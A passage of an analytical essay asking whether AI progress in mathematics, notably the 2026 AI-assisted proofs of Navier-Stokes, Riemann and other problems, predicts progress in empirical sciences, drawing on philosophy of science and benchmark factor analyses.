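Some scientists have concluded that a field without experiments is not properly scientific. Henry Gee, an editor at *Nature*, wrote that "No science can ever be historical". The philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) disagrees, arguing in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* that researchers who study the past use a different but not inferior kind of evidence.

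An experimenter starts with a hypothesis, creates the conditions it describes and varies everything else to rule out a misleading result. Historical scientists start with puzzling traces, propose competing explanations for them, and look for what Cleland calls a "smoking gun", a further trace that clearly favours one explanation over the others.

Before 1980, scientists had proposed disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about 30 times the usual concentration of iridium in the thin layer of rock that dates from the extinction. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and deep underground, so only an asteroid or volcanoes could plausibly have deposited it. In 1984 researchers reported that the same layer contained shocked quartz, which asteroid impacts produce but volcanoes don't.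 Most geologists accepted the impact before anyone had identified its crater. Palaeontologists still wanted evidence that the impact had caused the extinction, and detailed work on fossil ammonites later showed that species had died out quickly and all over the world.

Cleland explains that past events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to identify them. When a baseball breaks a window, it scatters glass over the floor, and a few of the pieces are enough to show what happened. Someone who wanted to hide the accident would have to remove each piece separately. Predicting the future is harder, because a short circuit burns down a house only if many other conditions hold, such as flammable material nearby and no sprinklers. Experimenters need controls because of these other conditions.

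The argument is a good reply to the vitamin example. Two explanations may fit the same two variables, but the real world contains many other variables, and one of them may settle the question. The argument works best for single events, such as an impact. An epidemiologist wants to know how much a vitamin improves health in general, which may leave no single trace. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, adds that Cleland's account fits much of historical geology, but that some important research in the field doesn't involve searching for a smoking gun.

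Scientists also have to be able to find and read the traces. Cleland requires only that they exist, even if they are too small or scattered for anyone to read. Geologists have little well-preserved rock from the end of the Permian period, so they have struggled to find out whether an asteroid caused that extinction too. But people have been too pessimistic about such limits before. According to *Elaborate plumage patterning in a Cretaceous bird*, scientists long thought the colours of fossil animals "essentially unknowable". Then they discovered that some fossils preserve melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment, and began to reconstruct black, brown, grey and iridescent feathers.

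AI could help by reading old field notes, re-examining museum specimens and proposing new explanations. But somebody often has to collect new evidence. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and his idea already explained more than its main rival. Half a century later, geologists discovered what Cleland calls the smoking gun for it, a pattern of magnetic stripes on the Atlantic sea floor. A more intelligent geologist in 1912 might have guessed the stripes existed, but would still have needed a ship to look for them.

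### Large archives and no laboratory

The lack of experiments can make prediction and classification easier to automate. Astronomers publish huge archives of images in standard formats, and an AI can analyze them without robots, chemicals or patients. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile was built to detect millions of changes in the sky every night, far more than people could inspect.

In January 2026, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency reported searching about 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Their AI tool took two and a half days to rank the images by how unusual they looked. The researchers examined the most promising ones and confirmed more than 1,300 odd objects, many of them merging galaxies. More than 800 had never appeared in the scientific literature, although some of the images were decades old.

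General-purpose models can also do such work with little training data. In 2025 Fiorenzo Stoppa and colleagues gave Google's Gemini model instructions and 15 labelled examples from each of three sky surveys, and asked it to separate real events, such as exploding stars, from false alarms, such as satellite trails. It was right about 93% of the time and wrote a short explanation of each decision.

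Astronomers can check these results by looking at the images or pointing another telescope at the object, but causal claims are harder to check. For example, massive galaxies that have stopped forming stars tend to contain large black holes. Energy from the black hole may have heated or expelled the gas that would have formed new stars, or the galaxy's earlier history may have both fed the black hole and used up the gas. An AI could predict from the size of the black hole whether a galaxy still forms stars, and it would be equally accurate under either explanation.

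As a substitute for an experiment, astronomers can simulate a galaxy with the black hole and then without it. AI can make such simulations much faster. But the result depends on how the programmers represented the black hole's effect on the gas, and that effect is what astronomers are trying to discover. Simulations are more useful when they also predict something else that a telescope can measure, such as the temperature of the gas.

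Human scientists face these limits too, so whether the limits delay a milestone depends on how it is defined. If AI only has to match human epidemiologists, it could succeed even if it can't separate the effect of wealth from that of the vitamin, because they can't either. If AI has to speed up science, the missing evidence matters much more. An AI might predict strokes from health records better than any doctor without being able to identify which of the factors it uses would prevent a stroke if doctors changed them. Epidemiology could therefore be one of the first fields where AI takes over prediction, even if it is one of the last where AI can explain causes.

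## Whether AI results in mathematics predict results in the empirical sciences

Unlike epidemiologists, mathematicians don't need patients or a decade of follow-up, and they don't have to rule out hidden causes such as wealth. Between May and November 2026, AI settled many of the most famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A single date for automated science becomes easier to defend if chemistry and medicine are likely to see similar results soon. But if AI succeeded because of features that only formal fields have, forecasters can learn little from its success about drug trials.

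### The results from May to November

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that even the best arrangement would give only slightly more than *n* pairs, but the model showed that far more are possible. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said he would have recommended the paper "without any hesitation" if a human had sent it to a leading journal.

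In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Fortune (2026) reported that the proof assistant Lean had already checked the proof by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has built much of his career around Lean, woke up to the news.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a fluid that follows them can ever reach infinite speed at some point, and the proof shows that it can.

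OpenAI followed this on October 6 with 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades.

Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Many computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis was true and used it to argue that other problems are hard too. OpenAI's method takes less than exponential time. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days,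 as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. That problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

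The next day, OpenAI settled roughly how many steps it takes to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, a question that had been open since the late 1960s. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps. One of the October manuscripts had shown that about *n*^2.25 steps are enough, and the new proof shows that no method built from arithmetic operations can do better. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field.

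### How AI found the Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes proof began with a strategy from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite series of well-behaved flows and combined them into one that reaches infinite speed. The outside force driving this combined flow was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, so somebody still had to find a version with a smooth force.

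OpenAI gave this task to about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents exchanged almost five million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

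One agent would have needed about a century to work the same number of hours. Ten thousand agents could do it in under four days because none of them had to wait for a cell to divide or a patient to fall ill.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Credit for the final step is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had announced closely related results 12 hours earlier. They had used OpenAI's models, among others, and Buckmaster seems to suggest in his statement that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from the pair's work.

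The theorem is about an idealized, infinitely divisible fluid, whereas water is made of molecules. The proof therefore shows what follows from the equations, but gives physicists no reason to expect infinite speeds in a real river. They would still have to measure where the equations stop describing the water.

### How AI found the Riemann proof

Work on the Riemann hypothesis took longer and needed more human guidance. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the problem. The hypothesis is about the points where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these points satisfy it. Claude failed to prove that all of them do, but it raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

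*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about how he and Claude went further. Alpöge had found a simple setting that combined two quite different ideas, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the primes. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. His timeline of the work starts with a result OpenAI released on October 6 and ends on November 16.

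Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts the months Alpöge spent directing Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A forecaster interested in full automation should therefore give more weight to the October results, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

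Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written proof checkers accepted it.

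### Proofs that nobody has read

Lean verified the theorem, but mathematicians had no explanation of it that a person could follow. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't itself prove.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that the Lean code therefore doesn't qualify. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the hypothesis is still settled. People may also come to understand the proof. According to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines by November 25.

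Another of OpenAI's October results shows how quickly an explanation can follow a proof. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule out Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical points that would have made primes behave very strangely. OpenAI's model ruled them out, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon competed to simplify the argument. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the argument to three pages.

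An unreadable result would be harder for empirical scientists to check than for mathematicians. Suppose an AI produced a 17-million-line theory of how a cell responds to a drug. No program could certify it, so biologists would have to either test its predictions one by one or understand it well enough to judge where it might fail.

Even in mathematics, checking a formal proof doesn't always check the readable one. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes doesn't correspond to OpenAI's written proof. The theorem is still proved, but readers of the written proof can't assume that its mistakes were found using Lean.

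AI also answered mathematical questions that people had already chosen. Riemann, Erdős and others had stated these problems precisely, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that they were worth solving. An ecologist who wonders why a valley is losing its plants doesn't start with a precisely stated problem. She has to decide what to measure, what would count as an explanation and whether the question is worth ten summers of fieldwork.

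Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, which also includes thinking of theorems and reorganizing results until they are clear. In October the blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated a productivity gain of about 50% from AI. AI could often do in minutes what used to take hours, but it was still bad at some of these other tasks. Dynomight compares this to flying from London to Rome ten times faster, which wouldn't shorten the trip by nearly that much because travellers still have to get to the airport and wait.

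### Why the results might carry over

Early theorem provers could only prove theorems, but most of the systems of 2026 are general language models. Claude, which worked with Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis, also designed proteins that attach to their targets and found the CRISPR-like repeats in viruses. A laboratory that wants an AI system for chemistry can start with one of these models instead of building its own from scratch.

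That is good evidence that one model can be useful in several fields, but weaker evidence of *transfer*, an improvement in one kind of work that results from training or progress in another. Developers train their models on biology papers as well as mathematics, so Claude might be just as good at designing proteins if its training had included no proofs.

The length of some proofs is another reason to expect AI results in mathematics to be followed by results in the empirical sciences. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it has about one chance in 23,000 of getting them all right. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. A system that finishes very long proofs must make very few mistakes or catch most of the ones it makes. Either ability would help it plan a year of experiments or find a flaw in a hundred-page drug application.

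AI's breadth of knowledge may also help in the empirical sciences. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is more than most specialists know. Biologists also have to combine results from distant specialities, and the results needed for some useful combinations may already be published. An amateur with a ChatGPT subscription solved another Erdős problem in 2026 with a trick that professionals had missed. The mathematician Terence Tao told Scientific American that people who looked at it had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Chemists may well have made similar mistakes.

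But scientists' long arguments usually contain facts about the world as well as deductions. Suppose a plan for a new drug depends on 20 independent assumptions about the body, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is about 12%, however carefully the AI reasons from them. The AI can raise that chance by choosing better assumptions, but beyond some point someone has to make a measurement.

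Forecasters also have a poor record on AI and mathematics, and their scepticism about other sciences may be equally mistaken. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before the announcement, they still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their numbers often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude itself gave a 0.05% probability of a proof in the following 40 days.

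Experts made the same mistake. After the October result on multiplying tables of numbers, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch thought that 2.25 might come to look like the best possible exponent if nobody improved on it for a month or so. He admits in Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it "never occurred" to him that somebody might prove that it was.

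Forecasters who correct for this can also overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on betting markets, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction. Forecasters can't infer from an error about one kind of problem how much to adjust their predictions about another.

### Why mathematics might be a special case

Developers can reliably score a model's attempts at mathematics, both during training and when choosing among its answers. Even some of the people most impressed by the Riemann proof limit their conclusions to work that can be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, regards the proof as a warning sign that people had named in advance. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalize to making AI very good at "anything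 you can definitely test", including making better AI. A five-year stroke trial is also a definite test, but it is too slow to train on.

The perfect check probably explains less of AI's success in mathematics than it first seems to. In Quanta Magazine's account of the Navier-Stokes work, Lean was used only after the agents had a proof. For 88 hours they apparently had to judge one another's arguments without it, and they reached a correct result. Their training may still have relied on problems with checkable answers. But if such training gives a model good judgement about unchecked arguments, some of that judgement might be useful in biology too.

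The fields differ more clearly in the cost of testing. OpenAI spent several million dollars producing the Navier-Stokes proof, and checking it cost little by comparison. For a stroke drug, most of the money goes to the trial.

Cheap tests also let companies try many problems and publish the successes. Fortnow and Gasarch note that AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it for the October release. Since it solved 372, it must have tried more than 3,700. The failures used only computing time. At the invented price of $50 million per drug trial, 3,700 trials would cost $185 billion.

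AI companies chose the field as well as the problems. Scientific American reports that they have concentrated on mathematics partly because its focus on objectivity suits their goal of building superhuman intelligence. If they had started with ecology, their results in 2026 might look much less impressive.

Yudkowsky rightly points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the challenge to watch, so nobody chose it afterwards because AI had solved it. This answers the suspicion, reasonable before November, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But the cost of repeated attempts still matters. Claude failed in August, and three months later Alpöge had guided it to a proof. A company whose stroke drug fails has to pay for a whole new trial before it can learn whether the next version works.

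A success rate below 10% is also very high for problems this difficult. Selection made it look as if the machine had solved every problem it tried, but it still solved hundreds that experts had failed to solve.

Kucharski, an epidemiologist, published a different objection a few weeks after the unit distance result. He compares the hope that mathematical AI will master intelligence with older attempts to turn human affairs into mathematics, such as the Prussian legal code of 1794, which had more than 17,000 articles and aimed to cover every possible case. The code still left technical terms undefined and gave no answer in many situations, so judges had to interpret it.

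Much of his argument is about law and politics, where people disagree about what they want, and it doesn't show that AI can't discover how a protein works. It applies better to epidemic modelling, where researchers have to decide which assumptions are defensible and what the model is for. Code that runs and gives the expected output can still rest on a bad choice. AI might become good at such choices, but its success with theorems isn't evidence that it has.

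### The growing chasm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They are discussing how to measure whether AI can automate AI research. Most such measurements use verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly, so they may make AI seem closer to doing the whole job than it is.

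Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two AI research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers.

This comparison is useful because AI researchers work with software, where experiments are fairly cheap and quick, so slow trials and a shortage of patients can't explain why the agents failed. The agents apparently lacked something that a human researcher contributes when nobody has specified what a good answer looks like. If so, AI could fall short in the empirical sciences even where a robot can run the experiments overnight.

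Two questions are a small sample, however, and the study appeared in July, before most of the year's largest mathematical results. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks can also grow while AI improves at both. If a model's score rises from 50 to 95 out of 100 on verifiable tasks and from 10 to 30 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 40 points to 65 even though the open-ended score triples. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the gap is a reason to expect different dates for different kinds of work, but not necessarily distant ones.

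### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

The most direct way to look for transfer is to train a model on mathematics and test it on something else. Huan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in the other areas.

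This comparison can't show why, because the models also differed in many other ways. Huan and colleagues therefore trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for the right ones.

The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved at mathematics and generalized well to other subjects, while the copies trained to imitate solutions often got worse at things they could already do. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the models' internal representations much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning apparently left most of the earlier knowledge in place and taught the model to use it better.

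This result gives some support to the expectation that AI results in mathematics predict results in other fields, since reinforcement learning is the method for which a perfect check matters most. It also shows that different kinds of mathematical training have different effects, so two models with equally good mathematics scores could differ greatly in how much they had gained in other fields.

The experiment used a small model by 2026 standards, and its science tests had known answers. A student can answer every question on a chemistry exam without being able to choose a worthwhile reaction to study. The results suggest that reasoning practice can help a model use scientific knowledge, but they don't show whether it helps a model make discoveries. Developers could repeat the experiment with a current model and have the two copies choose experiments for a robotic laboratory. If the copy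 trained on more mathematics needed fewer reactions to find a good catalyst, that would be much better evidence that mathematical ability transfers to empirical science.

### What experts predicted in 2025

Forecasts made before these results offer a partial test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked a panel of experts about AI in both mathematics and medicine. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. The panel also estimated what share of spending on newly approved drugs would go to AI-discovered drugs. The median estimates were 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040.

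AI met the first target in September 2026 with Navier-Stokes and again in November with the Riemann hypothesis. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that by mid-November the physicists OpenAI appointed to examine its proof of another prize problem, on the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics, had also affirmed the Lean version.

Even in mathematics, the date can depend on how the question is worded. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute still lists the hypothesis as active because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. A question about when the institute would award the prize would have had a later answer than one about when AI would find a proof.

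The early success is evidence that the panel underrated AI, but it doesn't show whether the panel did so in every field or only in mathematics. Suppose the chance of a solution by 2027 was 10% if the panel judged AI correctly, and 50% if it underrated AI in either of these ways. The Millennium Prize result then multiplies the odds of each kind of underrating, relative to correct judgment, by five, so the odds between the two kinds don't change.

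The drug forecasts could eventually distinguish between them, but nobody can score the forecasts yet. Even the 2027 and 2030 forecasts will be a poor test of what AI could do in 2026. If work on a drug started on the day of the Riemann announcement and took as long as Insilico expects rentosertib to take, the drug would reach patients in about 2037. The 2040 figure is the first that today's models could affect much by discovering new drugs, and it will arrive many years after forecasters need an answer.

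### An earlier test

Developers could get evidence much sooner by asking AI to predict the results of trials already under way. Hundreds of drug trials will report results over the next few years. Before each one does, researchers could have several generations of AI models predict whether the drug will beat its comparison treatment, and seal the predictions. Nobody would have to pay for an extra trial, and the results could not have been in any model's training data.

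If progress in mathematics predicts progress in medicine, models that are much better at proofs should also be better at predicting trial results. If they solve far more open problems but predict trial results no better than earlier models, mathematics has been a poor predictor. Researchers would need roughly 350 trials for each model to distinguish one that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time under the usual statistical standards, though testing both on the same trials could reduce that number.

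A newer model might also do better because its developers gave it more medical data. Researchers would therefore learn the most from the sealed predictions if they included two copies of the same model, one with extra mathematical training and one without. If the first copy did better, that would show that the mathematical training had helped. If the copies did equally well while newer models kept improving, something other than mathematical training would be driving the progress in medicine, and forecasters would have to track it separately.

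## Whether there is one general ability to do science

If extra mathematical training made a model better at predicting drug trial results, a likely explanation would be that both kinds of work use the same ability. A *general scientific capability* would be a single ability that raises performance in every field at once. Anyone who gives one date for automated science probably assumes that something like it exists.

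Philosophers have spent much longer on the related question of whether the sciences are parts of one thing. They mostly argue about theories and the world rather than the abilities of researchers, so resolving their debate wouldn't establish what AI can do. But the debate helps to separate several kinds of unity that are easy to confuse.

### Reducing every science to physics

In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan describes the simplest kind of reduction, in which one science explains another's law by identifying the things the law is about. For example, cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists can explain this because they know that baking soda is sodium bicarbonate and that sour things contain hydrogen ions, and that the two react to release carbon dioxide.

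Oppenheim and Putnam suggested in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958) that scientists might eventually reduce every science to physics. They sorted what scientists study into six levels: social groups, multicellular living things, cells, molecules, atoms and elementary particles. Everything above the lowest level consists of parts from the level below.

Scientists would then work downwards one step at a time. They might explain psychological laws by the behaviour of neurons, neurons by their chemistry, and molecules by atomic physics. Completing every step would reduce psychology to physics, even if nobody explained a thought directly in terms of electrons. Oppenheim and Putnam thought skipping the steps was a fantasy. Even after a complete reduction, they wrote, it would be "hopelessly impractical" to derive one person's behaviour from that person's particles.

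Their definition of reduction has two main requirements. The lower-level theory must explain every observation that the higher-level theory explains. It must also be at least as well organised, which means that it can be more complex only if it explains enough more to justify the complexity. They also allowed each level only the concepts that scientists normally use there. Otherwise, somebody could "explain" why water is transparent by inventing the property of being an atom of a transparent substance and saying that water's atoms have it.

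Oppenheim and Putnam considered a complete reduction credible enough to work towards, though they admitted that the effort might fail. They did not say that anyone had shown such a reduction to be possible.

### Why money is not a physical kind

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor accepted that every event in economics or psychology is also a physical event, but denied that economics therefore reduces to physics.

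Fodor's example is Gresham's law, which says roughly that bad money drives out good. If pure silver coins and debased ones have the same face value, people spend the debased coins and keep the silver. The law is about monetary exchanges. Each one is a physical event, but some use strings of shell beads, others use dollar bills, and others consist of signing a cheque. A physical description of them all would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", and it would have to include every form of money people could ever invent. Physicists have no law about the things on such a list, and he thought the list could match a natural category of physics only through "an accident on a cosmic scale".

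He expected the same problem in psychology. If a machine could have the same psychological states as a person, no description of neurons would cover both. He noted that progress in computer simulation could therefore undermine the traditional idea of a unified science.

Fodor's argument works well against the kind of reduction he defines, which requires a law connecting each concept of the higher science to a concept of physics. Oppenheim and Putnam asked only that the new physical theory explain the same observations as the theory it replaced, even if it didn't translate that theory's concepts. Money is still a difficulty for them, because a physicist who could explain a million exchanges one at a time would have a far messier theory than Gresham's law, and it might fail their requirement about organisation. The physicist might also never notice that the million events had anything in common.

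### Disorder in nature and in scientific methods

John Dupré goes further in *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity* (1996). He thinks there are many equally real ways to sort the same things, and that the right one depends on what somebody wants to know. His example in *Disorder* (Dupré, 2025) is cedar, a name carpenters use for wood that resists rot or repels moths, although some of it comes from junipers and cypresses. Even within biology, researchers use more than two dozen definitions of a species, based on evolutionary history, ecology, physiology or genetics, and these don't always pick out the same groups. Dupré sees no reason to expect sciences that sort the world differently for different purposes to converge on one theory.

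He also doubts that physics gives a complete account of what causes what. Anyone can predict very precisely what will happen to a rabbit in a small enclosure with a hungry fox, but nobody concludes from this that precise laws govern the ecology of the Amazon. He thinks physicists make a similar leap when they extend results from simple experiments to everything else.

Wilson (1996) disputes the argument from species in *Promiscuous Realism*, replying that biologists could combine the different considerations into one conception of a species, and that Dupré hasn't shown that unified natural kinds are impossible. The number of definitions in use is weak evidence by itself, since biologists might not have finished combining them.

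In the introduction to *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright describes the laws of nature as "a patchwork, not a pyramid". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007), she argues that exact regularities appear mainly where something, such as the walls and instruments of a laboratory, shields them from interference, and that the laws may not hold elsewhere. Cartwright says she based the argument on physics and economics rather than on untidy sciences such as biology.

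Scientists have precise models for few situations outside the laboratory, which is part of the evidence against universal laws. However, we would see the same thing if universal laws existed and most real situations were too complicated to calculate.

In *The Plurality of Science*, Patrick Suppes (1981) focused more on scientists' daily work. He granted that scientists share elementary mathematics and some statistics, but argued that their experimental methods differ so much that experts in one discipline generally can't read another's handbooks. Even physicists who study solids can't follow detailed accounts of methods from other parts of physics. Suppes had tried several times to read a neuroscience journal and concluded that it was only for people in nearby disciplines. He thought the languages of the sciences were diverging, and he welcomed this.

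### One reality, one method, one ability

These philosophers disagree about at least two claims. *One reality* is the claim that all sciences describe the same basic things, and that a theory of those things could explain everything else. *One method* is the claim that all sciences use the same standards and procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common method would not give the sciences a common content.

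Forecasters need a different claim, *one ability*: whatever makes a person or an AI good at research in one field also makes them good at research in the others.

Even if Oppenheim and Putnam were entirely right about reality, an AI that knew everything about particles still couldn't calculate whether wolves had changed the plants in a valley. Suppes gives an example from quantum chemistry, which is much closer to physics. Quantum chemistry follows from quantum mechanics, but solving its problems directly from the basic laws is as hopeless as playing perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. Chemists therefore have to find their own approximations, and skill at finding them might be quite separate from skill at physics.

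A shared method wouldn't be enough for a general ability to do science either. The robot scientist Adam followed the textbook scientific method very closely, but only for yeast.

The claim about ability could be true even if the other two were false. French and Japanese have very different grammars, and nobody can reduce one to the other, but a child can grow up speaking both. Similarly, one mind might learn every part of Cartwright's patchwork, a piece at a time. The handbooks that Suppes described as unreadable to outsiders would be much less of an obstacle for such a mind. A physicist can't follow a psychologist's handbook because learning to do so takes years, but developers can train a language model on both.

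How much there is to learn would still depend on how the laws of nature are organized. If they form a pyramid, knowledge from near the bottom should be useful almost everywhere. If they form a patchwork, even an excellent general learner will need new data for each patch, and its earlier success will help it less.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

The most obvious evidence for one general ability is that AI developers no longer need to build a new system for each field. Claude models have designed proteins, searched viral DNA and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, describes a broader move from specialised models that each solve one well-defined problem to systems that can read papers, make plans, run programs and write up results.

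These systems also seem to have similar weaknesses in different settings. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that AI did best on structured, checkable tasks. It did much worse when the work required new ideas or scientific judgement, although some systems could produce a complete research paper for about $15. If poor judgement has the same cause in every field, fixing it might improve AI in all of them within a short time, which would support the idea of a single date.

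In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a general factor, a single number for each pupil, explained much of this pattern. Researchers can look for a shared ability in AI models in the same way. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate how much of the variation a single number per model can reproduce.

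*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of dozens of openly available models on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning, mathematics and programming. One number per model accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham reported that the largest source of differences between models was a general factor. The second largest was how much better a model was at long practical tasks than at vision and mathematics. Burnham called this "Claudiness" because Claude models showed it so strongly at the time.

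Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number even if no two models have taken all the same tests. The index assumes that a model's score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula would fit badly if models good at chemistry tests were usually bad at programming tests, so its usefulness is some evidence of a common factor.

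### What a common factor does not show

A common factor describes a pattern in scores, and several causes could produce that pattern. Rich countries tend to have better hospitals, roads and universities than poor ones because they can pay for them. A statistician could summarise the quality of all three with one number, but nobody would expect a new motorway to improve the hospitals.

AI developers may be in the same position. A new model is usually trained with more computing power than the last one, and on more data about biology, law and programming. Its scores in these subjects would then rise together even if it had learned each one separately. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that a general factor can appear when each test draws on a different mixture of many small, unrelated abilities, because the mixtures overlap.

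Experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone and its results in other subjects improved, which suggests that at least some of the ability is shared.

The general factor also depends on which models and tests researchers include. If they include both tiny and huge models, the factor will be large, because the huge models are better at almost everything. Among a few leading models with nearly equal overall ability, differences between subjects matter more. The tests also consist mostly of questions with known answers. None of them measures how well a model would carry out years of fieldwork, so the factor can't show whether that ability goes with the others.

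### Specialised systems

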